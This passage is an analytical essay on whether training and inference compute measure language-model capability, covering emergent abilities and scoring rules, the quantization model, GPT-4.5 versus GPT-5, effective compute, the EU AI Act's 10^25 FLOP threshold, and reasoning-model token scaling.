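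Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, finding that on six tasks loss improved in small models while the scores stayed near chance. But they thought harsh marking was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model chooses among set answers and its steps can't earn partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice marking is harsh too. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the right one from 0.40 to 0.49 gains nothing, but a further rise to 0.51 earns full marks. LaMDA's jumps disappeared when they rescored it with the Brier score, which depends on the squared distance between 1 and the probability given to the right option. In BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

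Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities, so an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) went too far in taking the result to mean that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable. They also say that the best scoring rule depends on what people want, and people often want the harsh one. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches a stranger, so someone who needs correct numbers gets nothing useful from the first model in the table and quite a lot from the last.

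All the columns rank the five models identically, and the last is just e^(−10 × loss). The dispute over metrics therefore again depends on which scale has meaningful steps. Schaeffer and colleagues prefer smooth measures because they make forecasting easier, which is a good practical reason but doesn't settle that question.

### Many small skills in one smooth curve

A smooth curve can also hide real jumps. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a model learns in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a method such as addition, and a model either has it or lacks it.

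Predicting text requires some quanta much more often than others. In the model, the k-th most useful quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. Learning common quanta first reduces loss fastest. After a network has learned the first n, its remaining loss above the floor comes from the rarer ones, whose combined share falls as n^(−α). If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network with ten times the parameters learns ten times as many quanta, and this remaining loss follows a power law in parameters. The network learns each quantum suddenly, but each affects so few tokens that the jump isn't visible in the average loss. The mathematics resembles that of Dębowski's endless list of coin flips, except that quanta can be methods as well as facts.

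Michaud and colleagues first showed that this can happen. They built an artificial task from 500 puzzles. Solving each one meant determining whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros was odd or even. The frequency of the puzzles followed a power law, so some came up far more often than others. Larger networks solved more of the puzzles, roughly in order of frequency. Networks below a rough size failed at a given puzzle and those above it succeeded, yet the average loss fell smoothly as networks grew.

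The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models, an open family with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (excluding embeddings), on each of about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They can explain this by assuming that most tokens depend on several quanta. But they admit that it may be simpler to think of learning as smooth throughout, and that some of the abrupt drops may be noise.

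They also sorted 10,000 tokens into groups by how the smallest model's parameters would have to change to predict each one better. Many groups matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The theory predicts that group size falls as a power of rank, with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is consistent with the theory but also with many others.

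The scaling laws provide a harder test. If loss falls with parameters with exponent α, the model implies an exponent of α/(α + 1) for training text, which is always smaller. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for parameters, 0.076, implies 0.071 for text, but they measured 0.095. The gap is larger for the refitted Chinchilla formula, with 0.26 implied and 0.37 measured, though the original Chinchilla constants come closer, at 0.25 and 0.28. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge one likely reason, which is that larger networks also learn more efficiently from the same text, an effect their model ignores. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the model and suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. This would fit the many smooth token curves better, but quanta that are learned less abruptly are a weaker explanation of jumps.

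Scaling might also reorganize what a model does instead of adding to it. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Samuel Anderson (2026) compared the internal states of two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, as they reasoned step by step. On legal problems, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95 percent of the variation fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. It stayed at 501 on mathematics and hardly changed on science. The result is suggestive at most, because two models cannot establish a trend and these two came from different Llama releases (3 and 3.1).

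If the quantization model is roughly right, the number of quanta is a true quantity, with a zero. For models trained on the same text, you could also infer from the count which quanta each model had, because a model with 1,000 quanta would have the 1,000 most common ones. But a model trained on court judgments and one trained on chess games could have 1,000 each and share hardly any, so the count would be little help in predicting whether either had the quanta a particular task requires.

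### Predicting task scores from loss or compute

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier set of experiments and found that a simple formula linked a model's score to its loss on 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the rest, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed too much noise or too little trend to be useful.

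The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared how models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, performed on CoQA, a question-answering test. The RedPajama models improved sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models improved sooner when it was measured on computer code.

Larger models can still do better on the 61 percent of tasks outside the 39 percent figure, because a task where performance improves suddenly with scale counts as irregular. Some irregularities also came from the experiments. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, gave an erratic curve in one set of experiments and a clean one in another, and the two sets differed in details such as the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend in one set because the models' losses were too close together. Lourie and colleagues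 accept that better methods may remove some of the difficulty.

Cases where larger models do worse, known as inverse scaling, attracted a lot of attention in the early 2020s. Larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat common human falsehoods on TruthfulQA, as one might expect from better imitators of human text. But Wei and colleagues report that on a multiple-choice version of the test, the largest Gopher model did substantially better than chance, while smaller ones did not. A downward trend can therefore reverse, so extrapolating it is as risky as extrapolating an upward one.

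There is a more optimistic result from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted benchmark accuracy directly from training compute, without using loss. Their law is

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy (adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests), C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. It has the same form as the ten-token example, in which the negative log of the full-answer score is ten times the loss. They fitted it to smaller models and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times the compute. Across twelve benchmarks the average error was about 2 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on mathematical word problems.

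This is good evidence that compute causes capability in a regular way when the design, the training text and the ratio of tokens to parameters stay fixed. It doesn't settle the argument over emergence, because Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law only to models already at least 5 points above chance. They left out the models that had not yet shown the ability, which are the ones a forecaster of new abilities has to work from. A factor of 6.7 is also small beside the factor of about 70 between successive GPT models. And since every benchmark has its own A and α, the law can't be used to convert points gained on one test into points on another.

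Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to predict a language model's later test scores, instead of using a formula. Its inputs are the model's scores from the first 20 percent of training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 separate tokens. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 percentage points, against 3.6 for a standard curve based on average loss, even though the researchers gave that curve the true future losses.

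One version of the predictor used only past scores, and another added the average token probability. The version without the average did better on eight of the ten main benchmarks. Using the full set of token probabilities did help, so a model's predictions contain information about its abilities that averaging discards. But the predictor follows a training run that has already begun, so it doesn't prove that anyone can foresee what a much larger model will do.

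### Could anyone prove the strong scaling hypothesis wrong?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use the term "strong scaling hypothesis" for the claim that new abilities appear as loss falls. This claim is hard to test because it does not specify which abilities will appear or at what loss. Any new ability counts in its favour, and if an expected ability does not appear, a supporter can wait for a larger model.

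GPT-3's failure on the Word in Context benchmark looked like evidence against scaling until PaLM succeeded. If PaLM had failed too, a supporter of scaling could have asked for ten times the compute. A single success could confirm the claim that some larger model will have an ability, but no number of failures could refute it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin contrast this with the study of emergence in human cognition, where researchers start from abilities that people plainly have and propose how simpler parts could produce them, and those proposals can turn out to be wrong.

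Their remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and methods before they see the results. Before training starts on a new language model, for example, a forecaster could publish a prediction that a model of a stated design, trained on a stated mixture of text with 10^25 FLOP, will solve 30 to 45 percent of the problems on a named test under exact marking, although models with a hundredth of the compute solve fewer than 1 percent. A result of either 5 or 80 percent would count against her prediction.

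She would not have to guess, because the first two models in the ten-token table have losses that are easy to measure, 0.89 and 0.45, even though they get almost no full answers right. If each hundredfold increase in compute had halved the loss so far, she could project losses of 0.22, 0.11 and 0.05 for the next three models and predict full-answer scores of about 11, 35 and 60 percent. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4, as Krajewski and colleagues describe. It forecast the average log of the pass rate on a set of programming problems from models with as little as a thousandth of the compute, but results on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale. The method also needs smaller models that solve each problem at least occasionally, because the log of zero is undefined.

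An ability can be predicted and still count as emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition, which rules out only prediction by simple extrapolation from smaller models' performance. Schaeffer and colleagues treat unpredictability as part of the term's meaning, but a supporter of scaling loses nothing by dropping that requirement. As with most scientific predictions, a failed forecast would not by itself refute scaling, because the training text or the formula might be at fault. A long record of forecasts would still be informative, especially if the forecaster competed with a sceptic who always predicted that models performing at chance would stay there.

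Abilities that nobody has thought to test are harder to forecast. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often a skill would help to predict the training text, since rarer skills should appear later, but someone must first name the skill. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt that abilities shaped by human evolution and childhood are the right ones to look for in a language model. Registered forecasts can therefore test the claim that scaling produces particular abilities on particular tests. They cannot test the claim that scaling will "eventually" produce general intelligence until its supporters state how much compute should be enough and which results would show that it was not.

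## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: training compute as a measure of capability

Up to GPT-4, OpenAI trained each whole-numbered GPT model with about 100 times more compute than the one before, and each new model did better on most tests. Ranking the models by compute therefore gave the same order as ranking them by capability. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably broke this pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released only five months earlier, yet GPT-5 does better on many useful tasks.

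### What outsiders know about the compute

OpenAI has been vague about how much compute it used to train either model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document, describes the training data in general terms but gives no number of parameters, tokens or operations. In the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI calls GPT-4.5 its largest language model and claims a more than tenfold gain in "computational efficiency" over GPT-4.

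The remaining evidence about training compute is indirect. Glenn Lockwood's notes on *GPT 4.5* quote OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who said the company was aiming for another tenfold jump and needed more computing power than it had in any one cluster of machines. Lockwood also notes that OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, 15 times as much as for the earlier GPT-4o. GPT-5 costs $1.25. Larger models do more arithmetic per token, so a high price suggests a large model, but prices also depend on demand, hardware and profit margins.

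Estimates in FLOP are rough. The news site Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, estimates that GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 FLOP had it continued the old trend. Working back from that figure gives about 10^25 for GPT-4 and, after a tenfold jump, about 10^26 for GPT-4.5. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that two Chinese models took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5, which implies 3 to 6 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5. Epoch gives no FLOP figure for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 and claims only that GPT-4.5 very likely took more compute than GPT-5.

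Epoch's explanation depends on the difference between pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and post-training, which is all the training that follows. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make much better use of post-training by having models practise reasoning through problems before answering. Epoch illustrates the saving with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, the new methods could match its overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. These figures are rough. Epoch warns that the tenfold saving rests on limited data and varies by benchmark, and in a footnote it estimates that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than the roughly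 $500 million spent on xAI's Grok 4.

OpenAI could presumably have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because experiments on large models are slow, good post-training data takes a while to collect, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. If Epoch is right, OpenAI had found a better use for its compute, and GPT-5 is not evidence that more compute had stopped helping.

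The claim that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 depends on what one counts. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, but its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. If experiments count too, GPT-5 probably took more, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch also asks whether a small model's total should include the compute of a larger model that wrote some of its training text. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 is a group of models with a router that chooses among them, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) explains, so it is unclear which model's compute to report.

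### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano on the same tests

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) and the GPT-5 system card have four tests in common. GPT-5 nano is the smallest version of GPT-5.

| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 71.4% | 85.7% | 71.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 38.0% | 74.9% | 54.7% |
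| MMMU (questions with images) | 74.4% | 84.2% | 75.6% |
| SimpleQA (recalling facts without web search) | 62.5% | 55% | 11% |
| Price per million input tokens | $75 | $1.25 | $0.05 |

The comparison isn't perfectly fair. OpenAI left 23 of the 500 SWE-bench problems out of GPT-5's score, though counting them all as failures would lower it only to about 71 percent. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o scored 38 percent in the first document and 44 in the later one, perhaps because OpenAI had updated the model in between. GPT-4.5's 7.5-point lead over GPT-5 on that test is therefore not very reliable. Unlike GPT-4.5, the GPT-5 models also reason at length before answering, which takes more inference compute.

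None of this explains away the results for GPT-5 nano. GPT-4.5 costs 1,500 times as much per input token, yet GPT-5 nano ties with it on science and easily beats it on software, though it can recall hardly any of the facts. This is probably because a model needs many parameters to store many facts, whereas a small model can still learn good methods of working through a problem. Which of the two is more intelligent depends on how much knowledge counts as part of intelligence.

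OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4.5 describes "two axes of intelligence", one for knowledge and intuition and the other for reasoning. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) quotes Altman calling the model "a different kind of intelligence". Earlier the same month, he had published *Three Observations*, which treats intelligence as a single amount. Two axes can give a single amount, as a rectangle's two dimensions give its area, but this requires a rule for combining them, and Altman's formula contains none.

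GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 18 points on GPQA and by 27 on the 2024 papers of AIME, a mathematics competition. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a blog post, checks whether such gains were as large as one should expect. It uses eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months and presumably trained with similar methods, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that trend predicts for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. More compute caused more capability here, much as the scaling hypothesis predicts, but the amount of compute was no guide to how GPT-4.5 would compare with a model that OpenAI trained in a different way.

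### Small models that beat large ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that smaller models now routinely outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. Philipp Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* describes the plot as showing that compact models consistently outperform larger predecessors. Hooker credits techniques that add little training compute, such as training on examples of instructions and good answers, or distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux,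 Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) also rejects the assumption that scale drives improvements in performance.

Hooker's examples compare parameters, though, and the gap in compute can be much smaller. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the rule of six, that is about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon therefore has 22 times as many parameters but took only about 5 times as much compute, though Llama still outperformed it. BLOOM's developers trained it on about 2 tokens per parameter, a tenth of the Chinchilla ratio, so it was easy to beat for its size. Distillation also seems to take little compute partly because the small model's total leaves out the large model's compute.

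The best reply to Hooker uses the same leaderboard. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) combined about 5,000 existing results with some 2,000 new ones to estimate how well the best models do at each level of pre-training compute. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve with 98 percent of models scoring below it. At 10^24 FLOP, the curves are at 83 percent on a test of following instructions, 54 percent on hard mathematics and 42 percent on GPQA.

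They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 points of the intended 98 percent. In mathematics the ceiling kept rising, so later models beat the curve more often than intended. This is decent evidence that compute limits what developers can achieve with current methods, but I wouldn't give it too much weight. The periods were mostly three months long, and even a flat line that ignored compute was off by only 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the curve.

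Hooker's findings are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues. Hooker compares good small models with poor large ones, while the curve describes only the best models of each size. Compute can therefore be a fair guide to the best score developers can reach, even if it poorly predicts any one model's score.

### Barak's argument for FLOP as a local unit

In 2023 Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who later contributed to GPT-5, argued for using compute as a measure by comparing FLOP to dollars. Dollars are a poor measure of wealth across centuries or continents, but people with more dollars are generally richer than others in the same place and time. Barak argued that FLOP can similarly serve as a local unit of intelligence among models that share an architecture and whose developers follow good practice. He did not propose it as a scale for comparing people, elephants and GPT-4.

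He added that more than 99.9 percent of training goes into pre-training the base model, and concluded that nearly all of a model's intelligence comes from that stage. Post-training makes the model useful, much as a driver makes a forklift useful without making it stronger. Barak knew that well-tuned small models could compete fairly well in chatbot rankings against models with about 100 times the compute, but he treated that as a gain in usefulness.

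A training stage's share of total training is weak evidence of its share of a model's intelligence. A student may spend 10,000 hours reading and 50 hours learning algebra, but the algebra accounts for far more than half a percent of what she can do in mathematics. Post-training's share has also grown, from 1 percent of the cost to 9 percent in Epoch's illustration. Epoch cites an estimate that developers can scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months.

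Zhang and colleagues' results support Barak on some tasks. Base models come close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro, a test that relies heavily on knowledge, but fall well short of it in mathematics and in following instructions. Barak could answer that post-training only brings out mathematical ability that the base model already had. Perhaps it does, but if every gain from post-training counts as usefulness, no result could show that post-training made a model more intelligent. OpenAI drew a similar distinction when it called GPT-4.5 "innately smarter" than its small reasoning model o3-mini, which had scored 87 percent on AIME to GPT-4.5's 37.

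GPT-5 doesn't refute Barak's local claim, because OpenAI trained it by different methods. But forecasters usually have to compare models across years, when methods change. To measure those models in compute, they would need a way to convert between compute spent on one method and compute spent on another.

### Effective compute and the risk of circularity

Effective compute is an attempt to adjust training compute for improvements in algorithms. If a 2023 method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a 2025 method needs only 10^24, the newer method is ten times as efficient. A model trained with it on 10^25 FLOP therefore has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP in 2023 terms.

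In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how fast this efficiency grows, using over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The 90 percent interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 64 and 1.5 times. If the rate held for two years, the total gain would be between 2 and about 4,000 times. A later estimate by Ho and others, from December 2025, is about 6 times a year, also with wide uncertainty. OpenAI's claim of a more than tenfold gain between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which came out two years apart, is compatible with either estimate. If the claim refers to training, and GPT-4.5 also took ten times the raw compute, its effective compute was over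 100 times GPT-4's.

Researchers can count the operations used in training, but they have to infer efficiency from results. This could make the claim that capability rises with effective compute true by definition. Suppose models built with a reference method follow a rising curve, S = f(C), where S is the score and C the compute. If we define any other model's effective compute as the amount the reference method would have needed for the same score, then C_eff = f⁻¹(S), and S = f(C_eff) for every model, whatever it scores. GPT-5 did well on less raw compute, so we would conclude that its effective compute was high, but we would have concluded that it was low if GPT-5 had done badly.

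Economists adjust wages for prices, which they collect separately. If they adjusted wages for each worker's satisfaction instead, the finding that satisfaction rises with adjusted wages would be circular. Researchers can avoid the same circularity with compute by measuring a method's efficiency in small training runs, fixing the figure, and using it to predict how a large model will perform, since that prediction could be wrong. Ho and colleagues' estimate isn't entirely circular either, because they fitted one trend to many models, and any one model can do better or worse than the trend. But they measured how well models predict text, so their rate may not apply to science questions or software.

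A model's effective compute should also come out the same whichever test one uses to infer it, but GPT-5 nano's does not. GPQA implies that it has about as much effective compute as GPT-4.5, SWE-bench implies more, and SimpleQA implies much less. Separate figures for each ability might be useful for forecasting, but effective compute would then no longer measure how much intelligence a model has overall. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin already considered the strong scaling hypothesis untestable, and it becomes even harder to test if its supporters can also adjust a model's effective compute after seeing the results.

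### The 10^25 FLOP threshold in European law

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, uses the raw count. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has extra duties, including assessing the model's risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate other models using the criteria in Annex XIII. Three of these are inputs: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute. The rest include benchmark results, autonomy and the number of users. On Epoch's question about what to count, the Act's recitals are broad and include the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

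In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls such thresholds short-sighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Algorithmic progress can make a fixed threshold out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026. At a factor of 6 a year, it would take about 5 × 10^22. The LessWrong commenter estimates that the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, well under the threshold.

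Defenders of thresholds reply that compute is only a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, when there is no model to benchmark. The Act uses compute in roughly this way. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

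I think this reply answers the charge that compute is a bad measure of capability, because a filter only works if the most capable models roughly tend to be among those trained with the most compute, and it needs nothing more precise than that. It is a weaker answer to Hooker's worry about small models. If the filter flags a harmless model, a closer examination can correct the mistake, but a dangerous model below the threshold won't be examined unless someone has another reason to do so.

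### What outsiders can check in 2026

Developers of frontier models in 2026 mostly don't disclose training compute. The AI Act requires them to document it and give the figure to the Commission's AI Office on request, but not to publish it. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can see its price and run their own tests on it. If the developer releases the weights (the parameter values), anyone can count the parameters, but outsiders still have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens.

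For other models, outsiders can estimate compute from the hardware. A run on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and busy 40 percent of the time, would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. With half the chips and 60 days, the total would be about 10^26, and an outsider may have no way to tell which total is right. Epoch predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 in September 2026, and unless it publishes a figure, outsiders will have to use such estimates to judge the prediction.

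## Reasoning models: whether more tokens mean more thinking

Outsiders rarely know how much compute went into training a model, but anyone who pays for its answers can see roughly how many tokens they took. Those counts have grown greatly since 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In training, it attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the learning algorithm makes the steps that led to right answers more likely.

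*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) shows a model finding the largest zero of x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120. It tries small whole numbers until it finds that 2 is a zero, divides out (x − 2), factors what remains into (x + 12)(x − 5), and answers 5. A model that has to answer immediately makes one pass through its network, which takes about 2 operations per parameter however hard the question is. If it writes 5,000 tokens first, it makes 5,000 passes, and each one can use the results it has already written down. For a model of GPT-3's size, those passes take about 1.8 × 10^15 operations in total.

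### OpenAI's o1 and the curves since

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used, both in training the model to reason and in answering the problems. On the 2024 exams, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. Altman published his logarithmic formula for intelligence five months later.

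The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in November 2024 that the new curve was only an empirical generalization that would eventually stop holding, and that extra computation while answering helped with some problems and not others. OpenAI's own results gave him some support, since people preferred the answers of o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o's by a wide margin in data analysis and mathematics, but not on some language tasks.

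Two years later, Marcus looks right about the unevenness, but the gains have continued. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks at the UK's AI Security Institute. Published evaluations on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, typically allow a model about 1 million tokens per problem, counting both what it reads and what it writes. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 10 million. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, they raised the usual limit of 64,000 to 5 million. Scores on both tests kept rising well past the usual limits, while scores on some other benchmarks rose less. Newer models usually did better than older ones at large token budgets, so a test with one small budget can miss much of the difference between them.

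They recommend reporting capability as a function of inference compute instead of as a single score. This is sensible, but a function is harder to treat as an amount. If one model leads at 100,000 tokens and another at 10 million, which one is more capable depends on the token budget.

Token counts are also a poor guide to how two models will compare. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organizing scattered information, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used about a fifth as many tokens as GPT-6.1 Sol on one family of tasks and scored only 3.2 points lower. On another family, it used about a quarter as many and scored 27.1 points lower. Models may also leave a larger budget unused. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, models on a medium setting used only 7 to 20 percent of the available reasoning tokens. Accuracy rose sharply when the experimenters switched reasoning on and hardly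 changed after that.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Extra tokens can go into one longer line of reasoning or into many separate attempts at the same problem. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, call these sequential and parallel scaling. Separate attempts can raise the success rate even if no attempt is better than the others.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem 5 percent of the time, its attempts are independent, and a perfect checker picks out a right answer whenever there is one. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so the model and checker together succeed about 40 percent of the time. With 100 attempts, they succeed about 99 percent of the time, because the chance of failure falls to 0.95^100. The success rate rises because the model makes more attempts, not because it has become better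 at solving the problem.

The 5 percent has to be the model's chance of solving each problem, though. A model that always solves 5 problems in 100 and never solves the other 95 has the same average, but more attempts won't help it solve any more of them.

The benefit of generating more answers also depends on the checker that chooses among them. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, where it could submit 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points using a method for choosing among many candidates, and would have averaged 156 by choosing at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection method, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. When no checker is available, a system can take the most common of its answers. Doing this with 64 answers raised o1's score on AIME from 74 to 83 percent, but on GPQA's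 science questions only from 77.3 to 78.0 percent.

Even a steady gain with the log of compute can come from luck. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, compare solutions with Elo ratings, the system chess players use, in which a lead of d points means odds of 10^(d/400) to 1. Let one solver make n independent attempts at a task and an identical solver make m, and compare their best results. The best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the odds that it belongs to the first solver are n to m. Setting 10^(d/400) = n/m gives

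d = 400 log₁₀(n/m)

Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds 400 points, regardless of the solver's skill. A program that submitted random solutions would gain at the same rate, as long as no two solutions tied. Altman's formula has the same shape, so a curve of that shape is not by itself a sign of thinking. A steeper curve would be better evidence, because it would mean that a system gained more by using its earlier work than by starting afresh.

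Liu and colleagues tested four agents, language models that use tools and keep revising their work, on 14 open-ended problems with up to 100 million tokens per session. Several agents at first gained more than 400 rating points for each tenfold increase in tokens, but in the pooled results all four had fallen below that rate by the largest budgets. In programming contests, the agents levelled off within a day, while the strongest human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them. On a packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions beat using them in one long session by 264 points, equivalent to odds of about 4.6 to 1.

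Some newer models may make better use of a long session. *Infrathon* (2026) compared one long run with several short ones on six engineering tasks, using the same total computer time. OpenAI's Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, and Claude did on three. Long runs seem to help least when the first approach is wrong. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that train other models. Because the agent spent about 14 million extra tokens refining its initial strategy, they gained only one more problem on the 2025 AIME, which could have been chance.

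### Apple's puzzles and the replies

Harder problems should take more thinking, so if tokens measured thinking, a model should use more tokens on harder problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found that token use rose with difficulty only up to a point.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested models on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves for n disks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. Models had 25 tries at each size of puzzle, with up to 64,000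 tokens per try.

On easy puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat their reasoning versions and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty, and on the hardest puzzles both kinds of model scored about zero. The reasoning models used more tokens as the puzzles got harder, then fewer near the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed, although most of the models were well below their token limit. Even putting the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt did not help.

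Lawsen (2025) argues in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he credits mostly to Claude Opus, that the experiment's design caused the models' failures. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, so models scored zero on puzzles that cannot be solved. The longest Hanoi solutions also exceeded the output limit, since 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens at 10 tokens per move. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

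Shojaee and colleagues dropped the disputed puzzle sizes from a revised version. But the models had already begun to fail at 7 or 8 disks, which take 127 or 255 moves and fit easily within the token limits. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before those limits, and suggests that models cut long answers short, citing one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That is a poor explanation for River Crossing, where models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, because the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves.

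Exact marking may explain some of the collapse, just as it may explain some of the sudden jumps in ability. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of completing 31 moves without an error, a 28 percent chance for 127 moves and an 8 percent chance for 255. Exact marking would not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before the 50th move with 12 disks.

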